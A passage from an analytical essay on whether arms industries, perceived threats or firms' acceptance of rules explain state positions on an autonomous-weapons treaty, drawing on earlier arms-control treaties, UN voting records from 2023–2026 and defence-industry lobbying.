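
The size of a country's arms industry cannot explain a sudden change in its position, because factories and engineering teams take a decade or more to build, while a government can change its vote within a year. Companies may still contribute to the change if a new government listens to firms that the last one ignored.

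The effect of alliances is harder to isolate. Savolainen calls the return of mines "bottom-up" for NATO, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026), meaning that members on the eastern border forced the alliance to adjust. Sweden leads NATO's land force in Finland but remains in the mine ban and interprets it strictly. Its soldiers cannot help plan operations that use mines, transport mines or work in sectors where Finland has laid them, and they could face criminal liability. Allies that accepted different rules on autonomous weapons could have the same problem. A small state that depends on a larger ally therefore has a reason to see what the ally will sign before it signs anything itself.

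### Threatened states that disagree

The weakness of the threat view is that states facing the same danger take different positions. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states have abstained on the UN resolutions, and Estonia objects to a treaty. Creutz thinks these states probably abstained to keep every option open against Russia. Yet Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any of them, joined the other Nordic countries in the September 2025 call for negotiations. It supports banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, although it has not said clearly whether it wants a treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states all left the landmine ban because of Russia, so the threat was enough to align them on mines but not on autonomous weapons. The size of their industries does not explain the split either, since Finland has a larger arms industry than Estonia but is more open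 to restrictions.

Erling and Florkiewicz note that Norway is the exception among Russia's European neighbours in staying in the mine ban. Finland joined the ban in 2012. BASIC, a British think tank, observed in 2017 that Finland had done so although Russia had refused to join and most people thought Finland's defence depended on mines. Russia's absence from the treaty was thus as good a reason to stay out in 2012 as to leave in 2025, and Finland left because its judgement of what Russia might do had changed.

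Explaining a government's position by the danger it perceives risks circular reasoning, because almost any position looks like a response to danger if the position itself is the evidence of that perception. Savolainen's account avoids this by citing the fighting in Ukraine, which came before the decision.

Pakistan fits this view less well. It proposed a protocol with strict prohibitions, although it has fought several wars with India, a larger neighbour, and by the reasoning above should want to avoid binding limits. At the November Review Conference, Løvold reports, it told the other parties that their decision would make or break the convention's credibility. A weaker state may want limits because its rival can afford more of the weapons.

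Danger can lead a government towards a treaty or away from one, depending on whether it expects to gain or lose from unrestricted competition. That expectation depends partly on what its engineers and factories can produce, so industry can shape a position without any lobbying. A government with capable arms makers has less to fear from the race that a treaty would stop. India, which has the larger industry of the two, asks for room for military necessity.

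## The view that arms makers can accept rules, and the record of earlier treaties

Kytömäki (2014), in *The Defence Industry, Investors and the Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argued that common export standards could help arms companies because they would face fewer conflicting national rules and fewer competitors could win orders by exploiting loopholes. Both earlier views assume instead that a weapons company would always rather have no rules.

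Whether an arms maker benefits from a treaty depends largely on the limits its own government already imposes. If a government bars its manufacturers from selling to certain customers, and those customers buy from foreign rivals instead, a treaty that puts the same limit on the rivals costs the manufacturers nothing more and may bring back some business. A manufacturer in a country without such limits has the opposite interest, so two companies that make the same weapon can disagree about a treaty.

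Companies may also accept a rule to protect their reputation with lenders and shareholders. Kytömäki reports that 39 institutional investors with 3 trillion dollars of assets called in 2012 for a strong treaty on arms exports. A rule can reassure buyers too. A defence ministry has a reason to put off ordering a weapon if it doubts the weapon will still be legal in ten years, and a clear rule removes that doubt for weapons that comply.

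These gains outweigh the costs only if the product is a small part of the company's sales, the rule binds its main rivals, and the company can offer customers a compliant substitute. A company that earns 2 per cent of its revenue from a shell that a treaty would ban, and that also sells a guided shell the treaty would allow, can lose at most that 2 per cent, and less if its customers switch. A startup whose only product is the banned weapon could lose all its revenue.

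Few companies would campaign for a ban even when all three conditions hold. They would more likely put little effort into fighting it, or fight only over details.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that bans states from using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Few companies made such weapons. China's Norinco was offering its portable ZM-87 laser for export, and Lockheed Sanders was developing a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army. The Pentagon cancelled the Lockheed project that same month.

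The parties decided by consensus and no exporter blocked the text, although the United States did not join the protocol until 2009. Laser rangefinders, target designators and lasers that disable sensors stayed legal, even if they blind someone as a side effect, so companies that sold lasers to armies kept nearly all of their laser business. The three conditions held, but this was an easy test because the weapon had barely reached any army and generals had little to give up, whereas navies have relied on automatic guns for decades.

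Most armies stocked landmines. More than 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines, and Italian firms such as Valsella were among the leading exporters. But a mine cost only a few dollars, so the business was small for most large companies. In 1997 Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped make mines and asked them to stop. Seventeen agreed, including the electronics company Motorola. Alliant Techsystems, which had large Pentagon contracts for mines, refused.

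The Ottawa Convention also let manufacturers keep selling some mines. It allows a soldier who sees an enemy to set off a Claymore mine by hand, but not to connect the same mine to a tripwire. This distinction is close to the idea of human control in the talks on autonomous weapons, and it cost the Claymore's maker very little because the mine itself did not have to change.

Governments that wanted a ban on mines had moved the negotiations out of the CCW. Liu notes that they finished in 14 months and could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no exporter had a veto. The United States stayed out after the others refused an exception for mines in Korea, a decision that had more to do with war plans than with sales. Italy, France, Britain and Germany, all former producers, signed in December 1997. Russia, China and India did not. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, wrote in *Roundtable 9-14*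 (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of a book on arms exports, that the convention had nevertheless ended the trade in mines and cut accidental deaths by more than two-thirds. Producers outside the treaty did little to replace the lost supply, partly because Congress had already halted American exports in 1992. The states that recently left the convention did so because of the threat from Russia, not to resume selling mines.

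### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over an area. Many fail to explode and later kill civilians. Rich armies held large stocks, and several companies had newer models to sell, so cluster munitions were harder to ban than blinding lasers. Even so, France, Germany and Britain were among 46 states that agreed in Oslo in February 2007 to complete a ban by the end of 2008, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, a British journal.

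The final negotiations on the treaty banning cluster munitions took place in Dublin in May 2008. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history by a UN researcher who watched the talks, describes how Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who handled the definition of a cluster munition, asked the supporters of each proposed exemption to explain what their weapon did to civilians. Many people in the room knew that most of the proposals were attempts by states to keep weapons they already held.

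The final text exempts a weapon only if it meets all of several tests. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must find and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails, and deactivate itself if self-destruction also fails. The French-Swedish BONUS shell and the German SMArt 155, which carry two submunitions each, passed. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, made by the American company Textron, also sought out individual targets, but it carried too many submunitions and they were too light. Textron had sent representatives to brief researchers and campaigners, but this did not win the weapon an exemption.

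France also pressed for a weight limit that would keep its Apache runway-attack weapon outside the ban, and the negotiators added one. Spain led a last, unsuccessful attempt to exempt submunitions with electronic fuses. Slovakia, which produced a submunition with a mechanical self-destruct device, was unhappy with the result. Yet Spain signed the treaty that December, and Slovakia joined it in 2015.

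This record gives some support to the view that industries accept rules when they have a compliant substitute. France, Germany and Sweden could sign and keep their most modern shells. But the treaty's definition, which exempted those shells, also has a humanitarian explanation. Richard Moyes, a negotiator for the campaigners, argued that a cluster munition is defined by spreading explosive force across an area, which a shell that attacks two vehicles does not do. Spain's signature also suggests that a European government could accept losing a product once most of its partners had accepted the treaty.

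Outside Europe the conditions mostly failed. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, none of which has joined:

- in Asia and the Middle East, China, India, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea
- in and around Europe, Greece, Poland, Romania, Russia, Türkiye and Ukraine
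- elsewhere, Brazil, Egypt and the United States.

Most of these states are at war or expect that they might have to fight a neighbour, which fits the threat view. Brazil is an exception. It faces no comparable danger, but in 2018 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, named the Brazilian rocket maker Avibras as one of seven companies producing cluster munitions, alongside South Korean, Chinese and Indian firms. Brazil wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it seems to resist a ban when a national company sells the weapon and to favour one when less is at stake for its firms. One country is weak evidence, though, and different governments took the two positions.

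The convention has also affected companies in countries that did not join. Textron told investors in 2016 that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and the company then stopped making it. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had ceased production. But a large customer outside the treaty was enough to revive the business there. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new Israeli production under a three-year contract with the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) dates that contract to September 2025.

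Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have largely complied with it. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) records no confirmed use by any party since 2008, although Lithuania left in March 2025. The convention has 112 parties, but the Cluster Munition Monitor counted 1,063 casualties in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine, where both Russian and Ukrainian forces have used the weapons.

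### How Britain gave up its cluster munitions

Britain's top leaders made the decision late. In March 2007 the defence secretary had given up the "dumb" cluster munitions, which lie on the ground until something sets them off. The Ministry of Defence kept the M85, an artillery submunition that destroys itself if it fails to explode, and the M73, which Apache helicopters fire in rockets. In a statement that DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008) carried on 1 May, the ministry said that the M85 had been highly effective against Iraqi armour in 2003 and had helped save British soldiers' lives.

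Three weeks later, during the first week in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office announced that he had told the British negotiators to work for a ban and asked the ministry to reassess the two weapons. Campaigners had been feeding stories to the British press throughout. Borrie thinks the announcement effectively committed the government, because walking out afterwards would have been politically damaging.

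On 28 May the prime minister gave up both weapons. The journalist Colin Brown (2008) reported in *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* that the prime minister had overruled defence chiefs, who wanted to keep the self-destructing types for use against massed troops or insurgents. The change was so abrupt that on the same day a Foreign Office official, Cooke, wrote to MPs that the M85 did not count as "dumb". Twelve days later Cooke (2008) confirmed in *Human Rights Inquiry* that Britain had withdrawn the M85 and that the new convention prohibited it.

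According to the news report *Cluster bombs were used in Iraq and Lebanon*, the Foreign Office and the Department for International Development had long wanted to ban cluster bombs, while the Ministry of Defence fought to keep them. Resistance therefore came more from the ministry that bought the weapons than from any visible campaign by manufacturers. The M85 was an Israeli design, which probably made it easier to give up than a British one.

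In the talks on cluster munitions, British negotiators defended an ally's freedom to act for longer than any other point. The United States kept cluster munitions at bases in Britain, and the British delegation held out until the last night for wording that would protect Britain from liability for hosting them. It also demanded and won an exemption for munitions designed only for air defence. If governments treat autonomous weapons in the same way, they will protect their alliances and air defences before they protect weapons made for export.

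### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty obliges governments to refuse certain arms exports, such as those that would break a UN arms embargo, and to weigh the risk of serious abuses before they approve others. It does not ban any weapon. Abramson reports in *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* that the General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Of 22 leading arms exporters, only Russia and China did not support it.

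Export income did not decide national positions on the Arms Trade Treaty. European exporters needed foreign sales more than the United States did, but they backed the treaty earlier. Jennifer Erickson, a political scientist at Boston College, notes in an abstract on her page in the Women Also Know Stuff directory of academics that American companies depend on exports much less than others because the United States has the world's largest defence budget. Yet the United States cast the only vote against starting the treaty process in 2006 and changed its position only in 2009.

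In *Dangerous Trade*, the book discussed in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Erickson concludes that democratic governments backed the treaty because they wanted other governments to see them as responsible. She based this on 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, defence companies and experts, and on a comparison of arms exports from 1981 to 2010 with the buyers' human rights records. Officials remembered the credit states had won for the landmine ban, and they disliked being on the same side as the United States.

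The governments did this against the wishes of their defence industries. Once the governments had committed themselves, company representatives told Erickson, firms had to choose between helping to shape the treaty and accepting one shaped by people who did not "understand the realities of the business". They chose to help. On this evidence, industry's acceptance came after the political decision and did not cause it.

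In Britain, a scandal in the 1990s over arms sales to Saddam Hussein's Iraq led the Labour Party to promise cleaner exports, and it won the 1997 election. The promise surprised the British defence industry, according to *Dangerous Trade*, Weaver's summary of a talk by Erickson. After accepting stricter rules at home, Britain led the push for a European Union code of conduct in 1998 and then for the Arms Trade Treaty, using the European criteria as a model for the treaty. Erickson interprets this leadership as a way to share the costs of the rules with other countries.

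British companies came to support the Arms Trade Treaty in public. In a letter to The Times, Ward, Stocking and colleagues, including the heads of the Defence Manufacturers' Association, Oxfam GB and Amnesty International UK, argued that responsible exporters had nothing to fear from a treaty. Before the July 2012 negotiations, the trade association ADS backed a legally binding text and said British industry had worked with governments and campaigners since 2003 (Defence IQ's *UK Defence industry supports government position*). Industry elsewhere was slower. Kytömäki found that only a couple of defence industry experts took part in the UN meetings before 2011, the year the European trade association came out in favour.

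The Arms Trade Treaty required little of these companies. The chairman of BAE Systems said in 2014 that it would not affect the business, because the company already met British export rules. In Arms Control Association's *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty*, the American negotiator Thomas Countryman said that industry representatives were satisfied that it required no change to American regulations, and that it might begin to level the playing field with their competitors. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Arms Trade Treaty* makes the same point as a criticism, saying that arms companies had sat on the British delegation and "could not have asked for more".

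Joshua Busby, a reviewer in the roundtable, suggested that the wish for rivals to face the same rules might explain the exporters' support better than reputation does. Erickson replied that the people she interviewed saw the commitment as a material cost, not a gain. Her evidence is stronger on why governments moved first, while Busby's suggestion fits what the companies said later, when the remaining issue was how many of their rivals the treaty would cover.

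The Arms Trade Treaty's effect on exports seems small. Erickson found that governments which had already accepted similar standards mostly did not change what they sold, though her figures end before the treaty existed. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it and later withdrew, which the British government regretted (Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty*). India, a large importer, abstained because it thought the text favoured exporters. Erickson says the treaty's leaders were prepared to lose India's support if they could gain that of the United States.

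European industry still supports the Arms Trade Treaty, on certain terms. In an August 2026 statement to the treaty's members, *Arms Trade Treaty, 12th Conference of State Parties* (2026), the European trade association ASD offered governments help with export controls. It also asked that new initiatives stay aligned with national licensing authorities, which ASD's member companies already deal with. The record suggests that exporters will accept an international rule that resembles the one they already obey at home, which is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

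### What autonomy changes

Autonomy is a software function that manufacturers can put into naval guns, interceptors, loitering munitions and drones. When Germany renounced cluster munitions on 29 May 2008 (Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*), its companies lost one type of product, whereas a broad ban on weapons that select their own targets could cover most of a large manufacturer's catalogue. Until negotiators settle the definition, the manufacturer cannot estimate what share of its sales is at risk, so it has a reason to resist as a precaution.

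Compliance is also harder to verify. A technician can open a shell, then count and weigh the submunitions. A drone that attacks by itself may have the same camera and processor as one that waits for an operator's approval. The difference is in the code, which the manufacturer can change with an update after the inspector has left. Inspectors would need access to that code, which companies guard more closely than anything else, and Turkey has already objected to sharing it.

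The earlier treaties didn't depend on intrusive inspections. States report their stocks, and independent researchers collect evidence in the field, including remnants that show who made a weapon. Researchers established in this way that North Korean cluster munitions had been used in Ukraine in 2025. But a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person or the software chose the target. The drone's logs might, but the army that launched it usually holds them.

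This matters to companies as well as to diplomats. A firm that cannot tell whether its rivals comply with a rule has little to gain from it, and may fear that the rule will hold back only honest firms. The level playing field that helped to win over exporters in 2013 would be difficult to promise in AI arms control.

A compliant substitute may, however, be easier to produce. Israel Aerospace Industries may already have one in the Harop, whose operator can choose the target, though it would not satisfy customers who want a weapon that jamming cannot stop. Established manufacturers would therefore probably accept a requirement for human approval on many of their products but resist it on weapons for heavily jammed battlefields. Startups whose main selling point is that their weapons can work without an operator have fewer alternatives.

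### What each view leads one to expect

Exporters under low threat and importers under high threat are the most useful tests, because in each case industry and threat would lead one to expect different positions. An exporter under high threat is less useful, since one would expect some resistance on any of the three views. In that case, it matters more which clause the government opposes and whether the exemptions it requests match its own army's weapons or its foreign orders.

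The view that firms can accept rules is the easiest of the three to stretch, because it fits almost any position unless one first checks the size of the product, the position of rivals and whether a substitute is available. The table assumes a proposal for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. "Exporter" means a state that sells many more major weapons than it buys, and "high threat" means that its armed forces plan for war with a stronger or openly hostile neighbour.

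| State | If industry's interests decide | If threat decides | If firms can accept rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter under low threat | Opposes the treaty, especially limits on production and transfer, and hardens as foreign orders grow | Accepts the treaty or does not block it, whatever its firms sell | Accepts the treaty if it binds rivals and leaves firms a substitute; bargains over definitions that affect its products |
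| Exporter under high threat | Opposes the treaty; asks for exemptions that match its exports, and keeps asking if the danger fades | Opposes limits on use most strongly; asks for exemptions that match its own army's needs, including imported weapons | Opposes a broad ban, but accepts rules that its products already meet, such as operator approval |
| Importer under high threat | Has little reason to oppose the treaty unless it fears losing its suppliers | Opposes the treaty to keep the option of buying the weapons, unless it expects to lose an unrestricted race | Accepts the treaty if foreign firms offer compliant weapons that meet its needs |

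## Whether large arms exporters oppose limits more often

The three explanations differ on three points that public evidence can help settle, one of which is whether large arms exporters oppose limits more often. Only the industry view implies that large exporters would resist limits even when they face little danger.

If defence industries shape national positions, large arms exporters should oppose limits more often than other states. A government's position should also change when its industry does, rather than follow wars, elections and alliances while sales stay the same. Finally, firms should leave evidence of their influence, such as a company's request that later appears in its government's proposals. Voting records can test the first two predictions but not the third.

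### Four votes on four texts

The First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Austria leads the group of states that proposes it.

| Year | For, against, abstaining | Main request | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
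| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Two days of consultations in New York, open to all UN members | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 13 states, among them Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | CCW parties should finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
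| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states |

The names for 2023 come from the United Nations summary of the meeting, and those for 2025 come from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five states that voted against in October 2026 but not the nine that abstained.

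The resolutions make different requests, so a government can change its vote without changing its position. The 2023 resolution mostly requested a report. A year later the sponsors wanted talks in New York, where no state has a veto. The 2025 text dropped the New York talks and only encouraged "further exchanges", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), but it mentioned negotiation. The 2026 text went furthest, but won seven more votes than the 2025 text.

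High vote totals also hide earlier bargaining. Sponsors negotiate the wording before the committee votes, and a state that has weakened a text can then support it. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that "a small number of highly-militarised states", which it did not name, had weakened the 2024 resolution. If large exporters were among them, the final vote understates their resistance.

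Some states avoid the choice by not voting. Ukraine voted on many other drafts in the 2025 session but not on this one, so any comparison based on the vote leaves out the country that probably has the most experience of armed drones.

The full General Assembly votes on the committee's text each December, and its tallies differ from the committee's because different delegations attend. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports a 2023 vote of 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a United Nations record lists a 2025 vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The comparisons below use the committee votes unless otherwise noted.

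### The ten largest exporters

SIPRI's measure of major arms exports covers aircraft, ships, armoured vehicles, missiles and other large weapons. It counts the volume of deliveries rather than their price, and averages them over five years because one shipment of fighter aircraft can distort a single year. It excludes the smallest drones, as well as software sold separately from weapons.

| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2020–24 | 2023 vote | 2025 vote |
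|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | For | Against |
| France | 9.6% | For | For |
| Russia | 7.8% | Against | Against |
| China | 5.9% | Abstained | Abstained |
| Germany | 5.6% | For | For |
| Italy | 4.8% | For | For |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% | For | For |
| Israel | 3.1% | Abstained | Against |
| Spain | 3.0% | For | For |
| South Korea | 2.2% | For | For |

In 2025, four of these ten large exporters (40 per cent) did not vote in favour. China abstained, and Israel, Russia and the United States voted against. Of the other 159 states that voted, nine (about 6 per cent) did not vote in favour.

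The gap is too wide to explain by chance. Only about one in 300 random draws of ten states from the 169 voters would include four or more that withheld support. Large arms exports are therefore associated with resistance to this resolution, though the calculation does not show why.

The result is also fairly stable. In 2023, when the United States still voted in favour, three of the ten exporters withheld support, compared with 10 of the other 167 voters. Adding the eleventh-largest exporter, Turkey, which has 1.7 per cent of world arms exports and abstained in 2025, makes that year's count five out of eleven.

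The 2026 count is uncertain because it depends on which nine countries abstained. Israel, Russia and the United States voted against, so at least three of the same ten exporters withheld support. If China abstained again and no other large exporter did, four of the ten withheld support, compared with 10 of the other 167 voters. If China voted in favour, the figures are three of ten and 11 of 167. The exporters' share is higher in both cases, and would be higher still if Britain or South Korea abstained.

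Votes on single paragraphs give more detail, because a state can support a resolution and still object to part of it. The vote on the third operative paragraph of the 2025 text was 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions. South Korea supported the resolution as a whole, as France and Germany did, but unlike them it abstained on this paragraph. Japan, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also abstained. Five of the ten exporters voted against the paragraph or abstained, compared with 13 of the 143 other voters.

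### Exports or power

France and Germany are the clearest counterexamples to the industry view. They ranked second and fifth among the world's arms exporters, and both voted for the resolutions and asked for negotiations. If foreign sales drove positions, France should be among the strongest opponents. European exporters also depend more on foreign buyers than American ones do, yet the United States votes against the resolutions.

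Poland is a counterexample in the other direction, because it imports far more arms than it exports but abstained in 2025. South Korea, its main new supplier, voted in favour; SIPRI reports that Poland took 46 per cent of South Korea's major arms exports in 2020–24. Poland also has some arms production of its own, since its government insists that local firms help to make the weapons it imports, and the Polish company WB Group makes loitering munitions. Even so, Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus, abstained while six of the ten largest exporters voted in favour, as one would expect on the threat view.

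The four exporters that withheld support in 2025 all have nuclear weapons, and three are permanent members of the UN Security Council. Having nuclear weapons roughly indicates that a state either sees itself as a great power or faces a severe conflict, and it predicts the 2025 vote slightly better than exports do. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states withheld support, compared with eight of the other 160 voters.

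Combining the two characteristics makes it possible to see which one matters more:

| | Withheld support in 2025 | Voted in total |
|---|---|---|
| Large exporter with nuclear weapons | 4 (China, Israel, Russia, United States) | 6 |
| Large exporter without nuclear weapons | 0 | 4 (Germany, Italy, South Korea, Spain) |
| Nuclear weapons, not a large exporter | 1 (North Korea) | 3 |
| Neither | 8 | 156 |

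Large exporters without nuclear weapons all voted in favour, so exports alone had no visible effect in this group. The group is too small to support a firm conclusion, though, since a single South Korean abstention would raise the second row from zero to a quarter. Nuclear weapons don't fully explain the votes either, because Britain, France, India and Pakistan have them and voted in favour.

A better check is a resolution that did not threaten arms exports. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the nine countries against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the ten largest arms exporters voted against, compared with four of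 the other 161 voters. In the vote on autonomous weapons, three of the ten had voted against, compared with two of the other 159.

States do not sell their nuclear command systems abroad, so export income cannot explain that result. The five exporters opposed limits on systems their own armed forces operate. France and Britain had supported the resolution on autonomous weapons a few weeks earlier, but changed sides when the subject became their own nuclear forces. So exporters and other states can take different positions even when no commercial interest is involved, because the same few countries have the largest arsenals and the largest arms industries.

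Every three years the Netherlands proposes a resolution on transparency in armaments, which encourages states to report their weapons transfers to the UN. In 2025 the committee voted separately on one of its introductory paragraphs, with 120 states in favour and 30 abstaining. Two of the ten large exporters, Russia and the United States, abstained, as did 28 of the other 140 voters, a rate of 20 per cent in both groups. The large exporters did not vote as a bloc even on their own trade, though this is mild evidence because reporting sales is a much smaller burden for an exporter than giving up a product.

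Armed drone exports support the industry view better than total arms exports do. Many of the weapons that SIPRI counts, such as frigates and tanks, have little to do with the dispute, but armed drones are much closer to it. The best-known exporters of armed drones are China, Iran, Israel, Turkey and the United States, and none of them voted for the 2025 resolution. This pattern does not show in a ranking by exports of all major weapons, because Iran and Turkey are outside the top ten.

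The pattern among drone exporters is worth taking seriously, but it does not show whether sales or military need explains their positions. All five countries also use armed drones themselves, and their own operations did much to advertise the drones to buyers. The United States was already selling armed drones when it voted in favour in 2023 and 2024. The comparison does suggest that a useful measure of industrial interest would count the products a treaty would affect. The view that firms can accept rules implies the same.

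The share of world arms exports held by states that withheld support is a misleading measure of opposition. Ten states withheld support in 2025, and the exporters among them accounted for about 60 per cent of the world's major arms exports. Using the same export shares, the figure for 2023 would have been about 17 per cent. The number of states opposed in the committee stayed small, and the increase comes entirely from the United States, which exports more than the next seven countries combined. The figure is better used to estimate how much of the arms trade a treaty would miss if these states stayed outside it.

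### Positions that moved while industries stood still

The United States reversed its position after the change of president, while its share of world arms exports barely changed. SIPRI put that share at 42 per cent for 2019–23 and 43 per cent for 2020–24, but the two periods have four years in common, so a large change was unlikely.

The objection that the United States raised in 2023 does not explain its reversal. That year, its delegate supported the resolution but said that the United States would oppose any process that ran in parallel with the Geneva expert group. The United States nevertheless voted for the 2024 resolution, which created talks in New York, and then voted against the 2025 resolution, which required no such talks and directed the work back to Geneva.

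The reference to "future negotiation" is a more plausible reason, and Washington may have objected to that alone. But its other votes point to a broader change. On the same day it opposed two resolutions on military AI, one of which passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the same session it cast the only vote against the annual resolution on the nuclear test ban, in which US weapons exporters have no stake. A government that had become hostile to multilateral arms control in general would vote this way, whatever its companies wanted. Washington may also have listened to different companies than the previous administration did, which export shares would not show.

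Argentina moved in the same direction with a much smaller arms industry. It had co-sponsored a draft binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it abstained on the resolution and voted against the third operative paragraph. Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023, had aligned Argentina closely with the United States and Israel. In the 2025 session those three countries cast the only votes against a resolution on a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Argentina has few weapons exports to protect, so foreign policy is the simpler explanation for its change.

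Other states became more favourable. Mali and Niger voted against in 2023 and in favour in 2025, and neither has a sizeable arms industry. India also moved from opposition to support over this period, but it still abstained on the first and third operative paragraphs in 2025. The United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023 and voted in favour in 2025. Its state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes loitering munitions and has been looking for foreign buyers, so if its industry's interests had decided its vote, its position would probably have hardened.

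South Korea is a fairer test of whether positions follow sales, because its industry has changed a great deal. Its share of world arms exports rose from 0.9 per cent to 2.2 per cent in a decade, SIPRI reports, and in 2024 its largest arms maker, Hanwha, earned more abroad than at home for the first time. South Korea still voted for the resolution in both 2023 and 2025. Its abstention on the third operative paragraph in 2025 could reflect its growing commercial interest, but it could also reflect the threat from North Korea, which existed throughout this period.

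These changes rule out a simple version of the industry view, in which a country's vote can be predicted from its export figures. They do not show that industry is irrelevant, because a company's influence may stay constant for years and limit what any government will accept, and a comparison over time would miss it.

### Who was ready to negotiate

A government gives up little by voting for a resolution, and 156 states did so in 2025. Two months before that vote, in September, 42 states made a stronger commitment when they told the Geneva expert group that they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. A government that signs such a statement accepts a particular document as a starting point and gives up the option of waiting.

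Among the ten largest arms exporters, France and Germany signed the statement of readiness to negotiate, while China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. Counting only France and Germany, a fifth of the ten were ready to negotiate, compared with roughly a third of the other parties to the CCW. If Italy and Spain are added, the exporters' share is slightly higher than that of the other parties. By October 2026, when 50 states called for a strict mandate, Italy had joined France and Germany.

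On this measure, the large gap between exporters and other states in the committee vote mostly disappears, mainly because most states without an arms industry did not sign the statement either. Some of them have small missions in Geneva and follow the talks from a distance, and others may have disliked a detail of the draft. A state that did not sign may oppose a treaty or may just not have taken much interest, so the statement is better evidence about the states that signed than about the rest.

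The exporters that voted for the 2025 resolution were divided over whether to sign a statement that they were ready to negotiate. France and Germany signed, but Britain and South Korea, which export considerably less, did not. All five Nordic countries also signed, including Sweden and Norway, which sell fighter aircraft and missiles abroad. If larger exports made governments less willing to accept limits, Britain and South Korea should have been readier to negotiate than France and Germany.

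## What defence firms and startups have asked governments for

In lobbying registers, interviews and court files, defence firms mostly ask for orders, faster purchasing and better contract terms, and seldom mention a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. These sources are better evidence than vote counts, which cannot show whether a company asked its government to resist such limits.

Germany requires companies that lobby its parliament and government to register. Helsing, the Munich maker of strike drones and battlefield software, reported spending no more than 10,000 euros on lobbying in 2025, with lobbying staff equal to 0.01 of a full-time post, or about two working days in the year (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In the same entry, it listed defence policy and armaments among its interests and reported that it was not trying to change any specific law.

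I doubt the two days are a good measure of Helsing's influence. Defence ministries regularly discuss requirements and prices with their suppliers, and a company doesn't need a lobbyist for that. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf also worked in the ministry for two years from 2014 as a special adviser to the minister, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges European‑Only NATO East Flank, Demands Faster EU Defense Procurement*.

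The BDSV, Germany's defence industry association, lobbies more openly. Its register entry, published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2025), lists the Foreign Office, the Chancellery and the defence and economy ministries as recipients of its papers. One of its declared aims was to stop parts of a cybersecurity law. German arms makers have a route to the ministry whose diplomats negotiate in Geneva, but that law has little to do with limits on autonomous weapons.

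The UN's 2024 collection of views includes none from weapons makers. The UN printed only replies that arrived by 25 May and put later ones on a website, which slightly weakens the evidence that weapons makers did not reply.

### What executives say about human control

In a February 2026 interview, Scherf called for governments to order more weapons in Europe immediately and to change the EU's rigid procurement rules. He also said "We don't build autonomous killer machines" and "No machine decides." He said AI spares soldiers from checking images frame by frame and leaves them more time for judgement.

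His colleague Benjamin Tallis, speaking for himself at a conference in May 2025, described the matter differently. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Tallis argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates they have trained and tested. For many tasks, he saw no significant difference between delegating to a lower-ranking human and to a machine. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range already does something similar. Tallis added that losing an arms race to authoritarian states would be worse than being in one.

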